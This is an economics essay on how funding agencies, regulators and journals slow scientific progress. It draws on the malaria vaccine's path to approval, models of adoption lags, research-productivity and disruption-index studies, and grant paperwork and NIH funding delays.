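# Do institutions slow scientific and technological progress, and will they hold back AI?

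## How can institutions slow progress, and how would we know?

Institutions are the organisations and rules that decide which research gets money, what tests a result must pass, and who may publish, sell or use it. They include funding agencies, universities, journals, drug regulators, courts and firms. Each adds time between an idea and its use, and most reject some of the work that reaches them. Economists have long tried to work out how much this reduces progress, and whether safer medicines and more reliable findings justify the loss.

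AI has made the question more urgent, because it reduces the work in some steps far more than in others. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, supposes that machines come to do nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. DeBardeleben expects four things to stay scarce and hold science back: the choice of what to study, access to physical experiments, validation (checking whether a result is true), and the authority of someone who can answer for a decision. DeBardeleben also considers the objection that choosing and checking are largely reasoning, so AI should make them less scarce too. The essay partly agrees, but replies that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, and that public legitimacy has to come from an institution.

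There are early signs that hypotheses are piling up faster than scientists can test them. In September 2026 Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a survey of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and about 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists came from online panels, as Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, so heavy users of AI may be over-represented.

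People disagree about whether the slow steps will stay slow. Teslo argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) that regulation and clinical trials will limit medicine more than ever, and describes a dinner with an AI company employee who found this view naive. The employee expected AI to become "hyperpersuasive" soon, which would presumably remove the political obstacles as well as the scientific ones.

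### One vaccine, from idea to use

RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, passed through many kinds of institutions before reaching the children who needed it. Works in Progress' *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023) covers its history up to approval.

Funding for malaria research rose and fell with the priorities of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Army. In 1955 the WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria on the premise that existing tools, above all the pesticide DDT, would be enough. Field scientists left research to manage the campaign, and research funding shrank. It returned in the 1960s, when American troops in Vietnam encountered drug-resistant malaria and the Army wanted new treatments and a vaccine.

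A team that included scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research took on the research. In 1967 they injected mice with parasites weakened by X-rays. Later, 37% of the vaccinated mice caught malaria, compared with 90% of the others. In the early 1980s the team identified a protein on the parasite's surface, and the company that later became GSK helped them develop a vaccine based on it. After more than a dozen versions, one protected six out of seven volunteers in 1997. Some of the delay up to this point had little to do with institutions. In 1948 researchers had found a rodent that carried a suitable parasite, but laboratories abroad needed another 16 years to reproduce the parasite's full life cycle, because they kept their mosquitoes at about 30°C and the parasite needed about 20°C.

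Validation began in 1998 with a field trial in the Gambia. GSK agreed to go further only if someone shared the cost. The Malaria Vaccine Initiative at PATH, a health organisation, did so with a grant from the Gates Foundation. As a precaution, the researchers tested older children first, then younger ones, then infants. By 2015 the vaccine had spent 17 years in trials, compared with an average of eight for vaccines, at a cost of over $550 million.

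The European Medicines Agency gave the vaccine a favourable opinion in July 2015. But poorer countries and international funders rely on WHO's recommendation, and WHO asked for pilot programmes first. Researchers had to raise new money and hire new staff, so the pilots took four years to set up and started in 2019. WHO recommended the vaccine for wide use in October 2021.

GSK, meanwhile, had paused production, and when orders finally came, supply fell far short of demand. Gavi (2023), the alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, had 18 million doses to allocate for 2023 to 2025. It served twelve countries, though at least 28 had asked. Gavi estimated that demand would reach 40 to 60 million doses a year by 2026.

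National immunisation programmes are responsible for adoption, the spread of the vaccine into regular use. According to WHO's *Malaria vaccines (RTS,S and R21)* (2026), 25 African countries now offer malaria vaccines. Supply is no longer the limit now that a second vaccine, R21, is on the market, but most of these countries vaccinate fewer children than they planned because they lack the money.

### Lags, capacity limits and failures

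The four years between the European opinion and the first pilot doses were a lag, the time a step adds between an idea and its use. The 18 million doses were a capacity limit, the most a step can handle in a given period. Lags and capacity limits affect progress quite differently, though people tend to call both "slow".

A long wait need not reduce the number of projects finished each year, provided that many can run at once. If a regulator takes ten years to decide each application, can work on any number at once, and receives 50 a year, then after the first decade it will issue 50 decisions a year, with 500 applications in progress at any time. Cutting the wait to five years would produce a one-off extra 250 decisions as the backlog shrank, but the yearly number would then return to 50.

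If a regulator's staff can finish only 30 applications a year and firms send 50, the queue grows by 20 each year and the wait keeps getting longer. If AI then lets firms send 500 a year, this regulator will still issue 30 decisions a year ten years later, while a regulator with a long wait but no limit on how many applications it can process will issue 500.

Real institutions usually mix the two. A clinical trial occupies clinics, nurses and patients for as long as it runs. A hospital network with room for 100 trials at a time completes 50 a year if each lasts two years and 100 a year if each lasts one, so here a shorter wait raises output. This matters for malaria because only a few research sites in Africa can run large trials even now, as Works in Progress points out.

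An institutional failure is a rule or practice that slows progress more than its benefits justify. A long wait or a long queue doesn't prove that an institution has failed. The wait may produce valuable information, and the queue may exist because more inspectors would cost more than they are worth.

### What a fixed lag costs

Suppose that the best available technology improves at a steady rate g, and that it reaches users d years late. Write T(t) for the level available at time t and A(t) for the level in use. Then

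A(t) = T(t − d) = T(t) × exp(−gd).

A constant delay of d years lowers the level of technology in use to exp(−gd) times what it could be, but doesn't change its growth rate, g. Users stay d years behind. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) sets out this calculation for a lag that depends on the education of the people who decide whether to adopt a new technique. The same calculation applies if a regulator causes the lag.

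If technology improves by 2% a year (g) and institutions delay its use by five years (d), the level in use is about 10% below what it could be. If g is 10%, the same delay leaves it about 39% below, so delays matter more when technology improves faster. To hold the loss at 10% with technology improving five times as fast, institutions would have to cut the delay from five years to one.

If invention jumps from 2% to 10% a year, users notice nothing for five years, because the inventions reaching them in that time were made before the jump. Someone looking for the effects of a breakthrough during those years might wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

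Nelson and Phelps thought a fixed lag too crude, since people hurry more when the gain from a new technique is larger. In their second model the level in use rises each year by a fraction of the gap between it and the best available:

dA/dt = φ × (T − A),

where φ measures how quickly users catch up. In the long run the level in use again grows at the rate g, and it settles at φ/(φ + g) of the level available. Setting φ to 0.2, which makes the average lag five years, gives a loss of about 9% when technology improves by 2% a year and 33% when it improves by 10%. That is a little gentler than the fixed lag, with the same moral.

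### When a lag slows growth itself

Both models assume that outside factors set the rate of invention, which Nelson and Phelps list among their simplifications. This assumption is the most likely to fail, because a lag can itself reduce invention in two ways.

Delay raises the cost of research because investors wait longer for their return. Suppose a firm wants a return of 10% a year and is considering a project that costs $50 million now and would pay $100 million on approval. If approval comes in five years, that payment is worth about $62 million today and the project goes ahead. If it comes in ten, the payment is worth about $39 million and the project never starts. The effect is largest for inventions that take the longest to test. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives ageing as the extreme case. To show that a drug prolongs life, a company would have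 to follow large numbers of patients for decades, which has kept investors away. Economists have tried to measure the same effect for longer drug reviews.

An approval lag also delays what inventors learn from use. Suppose that each version of a device is 20% better than the last, that designing it takes two years, and that designers need to see the previous version in use before they can start. With no wait for approval, the device improves by about 9.5% a year. With a five-year wait, each version takes seven years and the improvement drops to about 2.6% a year. Here the lag cuts the growth rate because work on each new version can't start until the previous one is approved. If AI then reduced the design time to almost nothing, the rate would recover only to about 3.7%, because the five-year wait would remain. Weak-link models of whole economies produce a similar result on a larger scale.

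How often projects have to wait for their predecessors is an empirical question, and many don't. The malaria vaccines are a partial example of one project depending on another. WHO says lessons from the RTS,S pilots informed its view of R21 and made the development of further vaccines more efficient. It recommended R21 in October 2023, two years after RTS,S. If the pilots had begun sooner, those lessons would have come sooner too.

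### The inventions nobody sees

Measuring how much institutions slow progress is harder than showing how they could. RTS,S left a record of dates and costs because it survived. A vaccine that a company dropped in 1975 because it had no buyer left little record, and one that nobody thought worth starting left none. Histories of successful inventions therefore miss the cases where institutions did the most damage. They can also exaggerate the harm, because a writer who picks a famous delay has picked an unusually bad one.

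Comparing industries mixes the effect of a rule with the effect of the danger that prompted it. Makers of phone apps face fewer rules than drug makers and bring out new products much faster. But rules are often strictest where risks are greatest, and a dangerous product would take longer to perfect even without a regulator.

Researchers address this by looking for a natural experiment, an event or rule that affects some people or firms but not similar others. They usually analyse it with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group. Suppose two neighbouring states, East and West, both have firms that make medical devices. In 2020 East introduces a new permit and West does not.

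| New devices a year | Before 2020 | After 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| East (new permit) | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| West (no permit) | 80 | 92 | +12 |

East fell from 100 devices a year to 95 under the permit, while West gained 12 over the same period. If East would also have gained 12 without the permit, it would have reached 112, so the estimated loss is 17 devices a year rather than the five seen in East alone.

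The estimate depends on the assumption that the two states would have moved in parallel without the permit, which no one can observe. If East would have matched West's growth rate of 15% rather than adding the same twelve devices, the loss is 20 devices. If East brought in the permit because its devices had started to injure people, its industry might have slowed anyway. And if some firms moved from East to West to escape the permit, the method counts them twice, as a loss in East and as normal growth in West. Researchers can test some of this, for instance by checking whether the two states moved together in the years before 2020. They cannot use the method on a rule that applied to everyone at once, which excludes some of the biggest institutions.

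The malaria vaccine pilots used the same logic, but the organisers drew lots to decide which areas got the vaccine first, so there was no reason to expect the areas to differ otherwise. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024) describes how they divided parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi into 158 areas, some of which got the vaccine in 2019 and the rest later. In each group of areas, the researchers divided deaths among children in the eligible age range by deaths among other young children, then compared the two ratios. After two years, deaths from all causes except injury were 9% lower among children eligible for three doses, with a margin of error from no effect to an 18% reduction.

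### What a rule gives in return

Assessing a rule requires weighing how much it hinders innovation against the harm it prevents. The prevented harm is just as hard to see as the lost innovation, because nobody can identify the patients a rejected drug would have killed.

WHO was cautious in 2015 because of safety results from the vaccine's final trial, which had put about 3,000 children aged 5 to 17 months into each of three groups. *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* reports 11 and 10 cases of meningitis in the two vaccinated groups and one in the control group. Across all ages, 2.4% of vaccinated girls died, compared with 1.3% of girls in the control group. WHO doubted that the vaccine was responsible, partly because the meningitis cases were unrelated to the timing of the doses, but it wanted to be sure before recommending an injection for millions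 of healthy children.

The full four-year results of the pilots, which Joi (2026) reports in *Major study confirms impact of the malaria vaccine*, show 13% fewer child deaths and no excess of meningitis or of deaths among girls. In hindsight, then, children died because the vaccine was delayed. How many is uncertain, because doses would have been short even if the recommendation had come earlier, though the delay partly caused that shortage by stopping production.

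Nobody had these results in 2015, however, so it is fairer to judge WHO's decision by what each part of the wait achieved than by hindsight. The two years from 2019 to 2021 produced an answer to a serious question, and hundreds of thousands of children got the vaccine in the meantime. The four years before that produced no data and protected nobody in the pilot areas, because the study WHO had already asked for lacked money and staff. Those four years are a much better candidate for an institutional failure.

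## Has scientific and technological progress slowed, and why?

The malaria vaccine reached children years late, but one case can't show that progress as a whole has slowed. The long-run record looks steady, with US output per person growing by about 2% a year for a century and a half, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* points out. But productivity growth in rich countries began to falter about fifty years ago, even as governments and firms were hiring many more researchers. People who say that science has slowed often mean that there is less progress per researcher, not that overall progress is slower.

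### Eighteen times the researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure that return. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it, so that

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker gives an estimate of the number of researchers. In this model, growth equals that number times research productivity, so if the number rises tenfold while growth stays at 2% a year, productivity must have fallen by nine tenths.

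The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of 35% a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Crop research also became less productive. Yields of the main US crops grew by about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while the research effort behind them rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

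Bloom and colleagues found that, for cancer and heart disease, the years of life saved per clinical trial fell by roughly 6% to 10% a year, and the years saved per paper fell more slowly. The number of new drugs per research dollar also fell. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year, halving every 14 years.

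All these figures depend on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so a chip researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971. Percentages suit questions about living standards, but a fall in percentage growth per researcher doesn't mean researchers have become worse at their jobs.

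Growth theory has a compact way to express how fast the work gets harder. Write A for the stock of ideas and H for the number of researchers. Then

growth rate of A = δ × H × A^(−β),

where δ is a constant. If β is zero, as in the economist Paul Romer's model of 1990, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate for ever. If β is positive, each further percentage point costs more as ideas accumulate, and the number of researchers has to grow β times as fast as technology just to hold growth steady. In chips, researchers grew by about 7% a year and density by 35%, so β is about 0.2. For the whole economy Bloom and colleagues put it at about 3. Chips, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, are a mild one.

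### Do firms still invent as well as they did?

Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth rather than measuring them directly, so anything else that reduces growth looks like worse research. In a hypothetical example from Asterisk, farmers don't buy a better seed because a new variety seems risky, so yields stay flat and the plant breeders appear to have failed.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues therefore looked separately at the step from research to inventions and the step from inventions to growth in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first circulated in 2025). They matched US patents to the Census Bureau's records of private employers from 1977 onwards. Across all firms, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose, although they fell among companies listed on the stock market, the only ones that much of the earlier work had used. Breakthrough patents per dollar,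 meaning patents whose wording differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones, also rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research budget went on to obtain about 20% more patents, compared with about 40% more by the 2010s.

The link between inventions and growth has not weakened either. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the five years from 1977 and 3.7 points faster in the five years from 2012. But after accounting for firms' patents, size and age, Fort and colleagues found that the growth patenting firms had in common rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily. A firm's own inventions still seem to help it grow, but something that affects all these firms has got worse. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas, but they leave testing this to later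 work.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. In the equation above, each researcher's yearly output of new ideas is δ × A^(1−β). If β is between zero and one, that output rises as the stock of ideas grows, but more slowly than the stock, so the percentage gain per researcher still falls. Rising patents per dollar are therefore compatible with the β of 0.2 for chips. If each patent represents one new idea, rising patents per dollar are hard to reconcile with a β above one, such as the 3 for the whole economy. Fort and colleagues note that more patents from more research don't guarantee a faster-growing stock of patents.

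Patents are also a rough count of ideas, because firms keep some inventions secret and may have become more willing to patent the rest. Fort and colleagues answer that if firms had just been patenting more trivial things, the link between patents and growth should have weakened, and it didn't. That is a fair reply, but it shows only an association, since a firm thriving for other reasons may both patent more and sell more.

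In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) ask why managers have kept raising research budgets if research inside firms has become 8% to 10% less productive every year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate. They find that the return on an extra dollar of research in US manufacturing has doubled since the 1970s. They also infer that innovations go out of date faster because rivals' research overtakes them. Nokia, for instance, dropped its cheap smartphones when Apple and Google brought out better products. A firm that displaces a rival can earn a high return even if its product is only slightly better, but the economy gains only the slight improvement. Research could therefore become more profitable for firms without raising overall growth.

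### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Most academic science has no sales to measure. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used citations instead. Their CD index rests on the idea that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors obsolete, so that later authors cite it and stop citing the work it drew on. For each paper they take the works of the next five years and count those that cite only the paper (F), those that cite both the paper and something in its reference list (B), and those that cite only something in its reference list (R). Then

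CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

which runs from −1 to 1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because later authors had little reason to go back to Linus Pauling's mistaken triple helix. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on the structure of electrons, another Nobel-winning work, scores −0.22, because people who used it went on citing the theorem behind it.

Among 25 million papers, the average disruptiveness score fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010 in the social sciences, and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Among drug and medical patents, it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The number of highly disruptive works hardly changed, but their share fell because the total grew so much.

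Critics soon objected that the index drifts towards zero as reference lists get longer. A new paper scores 0.4 if six later papers cite only it, two cite it along with its references, and two cite only its references. If its reference list also included a few famous papers, so that 92 later works cited only the references, it would score 0.04, even though the citations to the new paper itself were unchanged. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) attributes the decline to this drift, and *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adds that scholars' citing habits have also changed.

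In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue that the measured decline mostly reflects databases getting better at recording references. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. A bug in plotting software had dropped nearly a million papers with that score from one of Park and colleagues' charts, though not from their averages. When Holst and colleagues left these papers out, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. They then checked 100 papers listed as having no references and found that 93 did have some.

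Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the database behind that last check was poor. It included editorials, obituaries and 24 Curious George picture books, none of which would be expected to cite anything. Of the 100 papers, 48 also appear in Web of Science, the database used for the original study, which lists references for 45 of them. Park and colleagues then applied their critics' correction for missing references to the original data, and the index for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. To account for longer reference lists, they shuffled citations at random while keeping the number of citations each paper made and received. With a version of the index that leaves out R, the real papers became less disruptive over time, but the shuffled ones did not.

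Park and colleagues make a stronger case than their critics that there was a decline, but the critics are more convincing that it was smaller than first reported. The remaining decline of 0.082 is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, as the reply notes, but it is less than a quarter of the falls in the social and physical sciences that made the 2023 paper famous. The original study also found less variety in the words used in titles, but this is weak evidence of a decline because the ratio of different words to all words tends to fall as a body of text grows.

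Scientists' judgement provides a check that doesn't depend on citations. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?* cites a survey in which Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked researchers to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The researchers rated the later discoveries about as important as the earlier ones. A far larger workforce was therefore producing major discoveries at a roughly constant rate, the same pattern that Bloom and colleagues found in industry.

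### Easier discoveries first, or more to learn?

Progress may have slowed because researchers made the easier discoveries first. If so, each field should slow as it ages and speed up again when a new instrument or theory makes more discoveries possible. Park and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely because disruptiveness fell at similar rates in every field, and they see no reason for all fields to run out of easy discoveries together. But a flaw in the index would also produce similar falls everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is better. They point out that new fields with easy problems, such as genetics and computer science, keep emerging. However, research productivity also fell in the figures for the whole economy, which include these new fields.

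In 2026 AI systems solved many famous open problems in mathematics. This is evidence against the claim that the remaining problems were simply too hard, though they may still have needed far more reasoning than earlier ones. It also doesn't show that institutions had been holding mathematicians back, because the change was the arrival of cheap reasoning rather than better funding or journals.

Benjamin Jones proposed a different reason in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009). The more that is known in a field, the longer a newcomer has to study before adding to it. If so, inventors should make their first invention later in life, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. Jones found all three in US patent records. Each decade, the age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years and team size grew by about 17%. Fort and colleagues point out that Jones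 used a model to explain how this could slow growth, but didn't link age or team size to output in the data. Longer training may also have an institutional cause, if universities demand more years of study than the work requires.

### Weak competition and safe science

A third explanation is that better firms no longer displace worse ones in the market. If so, growth should slow even while firms keep inventing at the old rate, which fits the results of Fort and colleagues well. Asterisk also cites Decker and colleagues, who found that US firms' own productivity kept growing as before while less productive firms gained market share. In a model by Akcigit and Ates, nearly all the loss of dynamism comes from lagging firms failing to catch up with the leaders.

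Why they fail to catch up is less clear. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* lists several possible reasons, including large firms that use political connections to protect themselves. (One of Fort's co-authors, Nathan Goldschlag, works there.) Some have little to do with institutions. For example, the labour force has grown more slowly since the 1970s, which reduced the rate at which people start new firms. Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone can't explain the loss of dynamism.

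Weak competition can't explain all of the fall in research productivity, which has been declining in the US economy since the 1930s, long before these changes. And the figures for chips count transistors per chip, a number that depends much less than sales do on which company wins the market.

The remaining explanation is that scientific institutions reward safe work. Universities judge researchers by how many papers they publish, because counting papers is easier than measuring progress. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that publishing so many papers entrenches established ideas, since readers with limited time turn to work that is already well known. Writing an unusual paper is therefore a career risk. If this explanation is right, new ideas should appear when an established figure no longer dominates a field.

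Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). Among nearly 13,000 elite life scientists in the US, they identified 452 who died while still active in research. They compared the narrow subfields where these stars had worked with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a death, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about a fifth relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

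Few of the stars edited journals or sat on NIH grant panels when they died, so most of them can't have been blocking rivals directly. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. They were also less likely to enter a field where the star's surviving collaborators controlled funding or journals, which is the clearest evidence here of an institutional effect.

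This is the best causal evidence that established scientists keep new ideas out, and the effect is modest. The evidence comes from one group of sciences, and some of the gain from newcomers only offsets the drop in the collaborators' output. It also doesn't show that the problem has grown. If stars deterred outsiders just as much in 1950, they have slowed science all along and didn't contribute to its decline.

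### How much of the fall could institutions explain?

None of these studies divides the slowdown among its causes, and any exact percentage would be a guess. But the size of the fall limits how much of it institutions can have caused. To cause a decline of 5% a year on their own, they would have had to waste a further 5% of researchers' remaining effectiveness every year for decades. Suppose that institutions wasted no research effort in the 1930s and now waste half of it. That would have halved research productivity, which has fallen to less than a twentieth of its earlier level. Even on this extreme assumption, other causes would have to account for a more than tenfold fall. Research productivity in chipmaking also fell, by 7% a year, even though chip firms compete hard and don't depend on grant committees for most of their research.

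Most of the long decline in research productivity therefore probably happened because easier discoveries are running out and researchers have more to learn. Institutions are a more plausible cause of the weaker growth across firms since the 1990s, because competition policy and regulation affect how easily a better firm can replace a worse one. How much of that weaker growth they caused is still unknown.

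However, reforming an institution can be worthwhile even if it did not cause the slowdown. A funding rule that has wasted a tenth of every researcher's time since 1950 would explain none of the decline, but abolishing it would be like hiring a ninth more researchers at no cost.

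## How much research is lost to funding rules and delays?

The figure of a tenth of researchers' time wasted in that example was made up, but scientists do spend a lot of time winning and keeping funding. Much academic research in the US depends on project grants, which pay for a specified piece of work over a fixed number of years. The most common project grant at NIH is the R01, which biomedical scientists generally need before they can run their own laboratory.

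### How a project grant works

The head of a laboratory, or principal investigator, writes a proposal with a budget and submits it through a university. A panel of outside scientists scores it, and the NIH institute responsible for the field decides which of the best-scoring proposals it can afford. Even when a proposal succeeds on the first attempt, the money typically arrives 8 to 20 months after submission, according to an NIH guide cited in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024).

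An R01 usually lasts four or five years. NIH has traditionally released the money a year at a time, after a progress report. To extend the grant, the investigator has to compete again, and usually applies about a year before the money runs out. During the grant, the laboratory also has to account for its spending and get approval for any work on animals or people.

*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) found that the median laboratory with a single R01 had four people on its grants and spent $17,100 a month, about 80% of it on wages. So when a payment is late, the laboratory soon has to decide which staff it can keep.

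### Time spent on requirements

The Federal Demonstration Partnership is a group of US universities and federal agencies that tries to reduce research paperwork. In 2018 it surveyed principal investigators with federal grants, and 11,167 replied. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports that respondents spent 44.3% of their federally funded research time, or about 12 hours a week, on meeting requirements. The figure was 42.3% in both earlier surveys, from 2005 and 2012.

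In the *2012 Faculty Workload Survey*, Schneider, Ness and colleagues (2014) asked investigators to divide the time they gave to federal projects among five activities. The investigators reported spending 42% of that time on activities other than active research. This figure includes much more than red tape, though people often quote it as the share of scientists' time that goes on red tape alone.

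| Activity | Share of time | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Active research | 57.7% | Reading, designing studies, experiments, analysis, publishing |
| Writing proposals | 15.4% | Proposals and their budgets |
| Administration before the award | 5.7% | Approvals, protocols, security plans |
| Administration after the award | 13.6% | Buying supplies, budgets, managing staff, safety, compliance |
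| Writing reports | 7.6% | Progress and final reports |

Someone has to buy supplies and manage staff no matter who funds the research. Schneider and colleagues also concede that writing parts of a proposal or report may contribute to the science, since it can force an investigator to think a study through.

Respondents estimated their hours from memory. Only 20% of the people invited in 2018 took part, according to the University of Miami's *FDP Meeting* (2018), and those most annoyed by paperwork may have been the most likely to reply. But the survey also misses a large burden on researchers without grants. The Partnership could invite only grant holders, because agencies don't publish the names of rejected applicants.

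In *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013) estimated that researchers spent about 550 working years on 3,727 proposals in a single round of Australia's main medical funding scheme. About a fifth of the proposals succeeded, so researchers spent nearly three quarters of a working year on proposals for each grant awarded.

In 2012, American investigators thought that skilled administrative help could take over about 27% of the time they spent on requirements, which would reduce requirements' share of their federal research time from 42% to about 31%. That estimate covers work they could hand to someone else, who would also have to be paid, and doesn't measure how much work agencies could abolish. Investigators also wouldn't spend all the time they gained on research. When agencies relaxed some rules in the 1990s, investigators told the Partnership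 that 90% of the time they saved went to scholarly work, and that 73% of that scholarly time went directly to research. At those rates, the extra help would raise investigators' research time by about 13%. Output would probably rise by less, because the survey figures leave out the postdoctoral researchers, students and technicians who do much of the work in a laboratory.

That would still be a large gain from a change in paperwork. The lost time can't explain much of the decline in research productivity, though, because the share rose by only two percentage points between 2005 and 2018.

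This stability is odd, given how quickly the rules have multiplied. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), a report from the bodies that advise the US government on science, found that 62% of the research rules adopted or substantially changed since 1991 date from 2014 to 2024. The survey ended too early to capture many of these. Universities have also hired staff to handle the rules, which saves researchers time but costs money. Universities with more than $100 million a year in federal research funds estimate that NIH's data-sharing policy costs each of them nearly $1.4 million a year. Smaller institutions estimate just over $1 million each, out of much smaller budgets.

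The National Academies committee set out 53 options for simpler rules, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. It wants agencies to agree on common requirements, match the amount of scrutiny to the risk, and use technology to make compliance easier. For example, researchers could use one standard biography for every agency. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, describes another option, a two-stage application that begins with a letter of intent. If agencies turned down weak ideas at that stage, fewer people would write full proposals that fail.

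*Downsizing vs. Streamlining*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts 22 of the 53 options as dealing with fragmentation between agencies. These are the easiest to defend, because filling in the same information on a second form protects nobody. Rules on animal care and human subjects are harder to dismiss, because they exist to prevent real harm. But in 2012 almost 80% of investigators who worked with animals said that animal-care rules took substantial time from their research, and about 70% said the same of the rules on human subjects. The National Academies defend careful oversight of such work, but complain that agencies often apply the same scrutiny to studies with little risk, and that universities, afraid of penalties, interpret the rules more strictly than the government requires.

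Similar proposals have failed before. In 2016 Congress authorised a board to coordinate research rules, but the government never set it up, and the authority lapsed in 2021. Leshner and Helman (2026), who led the work on the National Academies report, explain in *Simplify Research Regulations* that agencies get credit for pursuing their own missions but not for agreeing with each other. Each agency's rules may make sense on their own, but a researcher with three funders has to follow all three sets.

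### When the money arrives late

Between 2005 and 2018, about a fifth of the R01 grants that NIH renewed had a funding gap of more than 30 days between grant periods. Tham used these gaps as a natural experiment, comparing the affected laboratories with others whose R01s had also expired but whose new money came within 30 days. Every laboratory in the study won its renewal, so the results don't show what happens to laboratories that lose their grants altogether.

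Laboratories with a single R01 and a late renewal spent 52% less from their NIH grants than the comparison group over the 16 months that began three months before the old grant expired. In the worst month they spent 96% less. They caught up about nine months after expiry. Laboratories with several R01s kept their spending steady because they could move people between grants.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the disruption. Some of the difference probably came from investigators who knew their renewal was coming and started spending the new money early. Tham also couldn't see how much universities paid from their own funds, although an administrator said such money was harder to get for staff than for other costs.

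Tham found no detectable effect on publications. For laboratories with one R01, the estimated effect over the next five years is close to zero, with a margin of error of roughly 3% either way. That rules out a large lasting drop in the number of papers, but papers appear long after the work behind them and don't show who left the laboratory.

Tham and colleagues linked about 4,200 people from laboratories with a single R01 grant to US tax and earnings records. They compared staff in laboratories that had a funding gap of more than 30 days with staff in laboratories whose grants expired in the same year but were renewed without a gap. A funding gap made people 3 percentage points more likely to have no US earnings over the following five years.

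Tham and colleagues describe this as an increase of almost 40%, measured against the rise in the comparison group. In that group, the share of people without US earnings rose by 8.1 points, from 4.2% in the year before expiry to 12.3% five years later, as people moved on in the normal course of their careers. The 3 extra points are nearly 40% of that rise, but only about a quarter of the 12.3%.

Students and postdoctoral researchers were affected most. The share of them without US earnings rose by 6.1 percentage points, while faculty were unaffected. About half of the additional people without US earnings seem to have left the country, and most published less afterwards. Those who kept working in the US earned 20% less than their counterparts. Funding gaps of more than three months did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that universities struggle to cover even a brief delay.

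The loss across the whole system was small in ordinary years. If a fifth of renewals come late and each late renewal drives out 3% of the staff, laboratories with a single R01 lose about 0.6% of their staff per renewal on average. Three quarters of the people in the study worked in laboratories with several R01s, where funding gaps had no measurable effect on careers.

NIH has a reason to wait, because Congress usually passes the budget late and an institute that holds money back can give it to a better proposal later in the year. But institutes facing the same uncertainty have behaved very differently. In fiscal year 1996, when the government shut down twice, more than 40% of renewed projects at the National Cancer Institute had a gap in funding, compared with just over 10% at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Institutes could therefore have avoided much of the delay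 without any change in the law.

### The delays of 2025 and 2026

Delays have since become much more common. NIH committed its full budget in both the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, which end on 30 September, but it made fewer awards, and later, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). From May to July 2025, NIH's total commitments to outside researchers were about 20% behind the previous year's. A government shutdown then disrupted funding again from 1 October to 11 November. By 20 March 2026, NIH had committed 34% less than at the same point in fiscal 2024, and new awards were 63% below their five-year average, according to AAMC's *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026* (2026).

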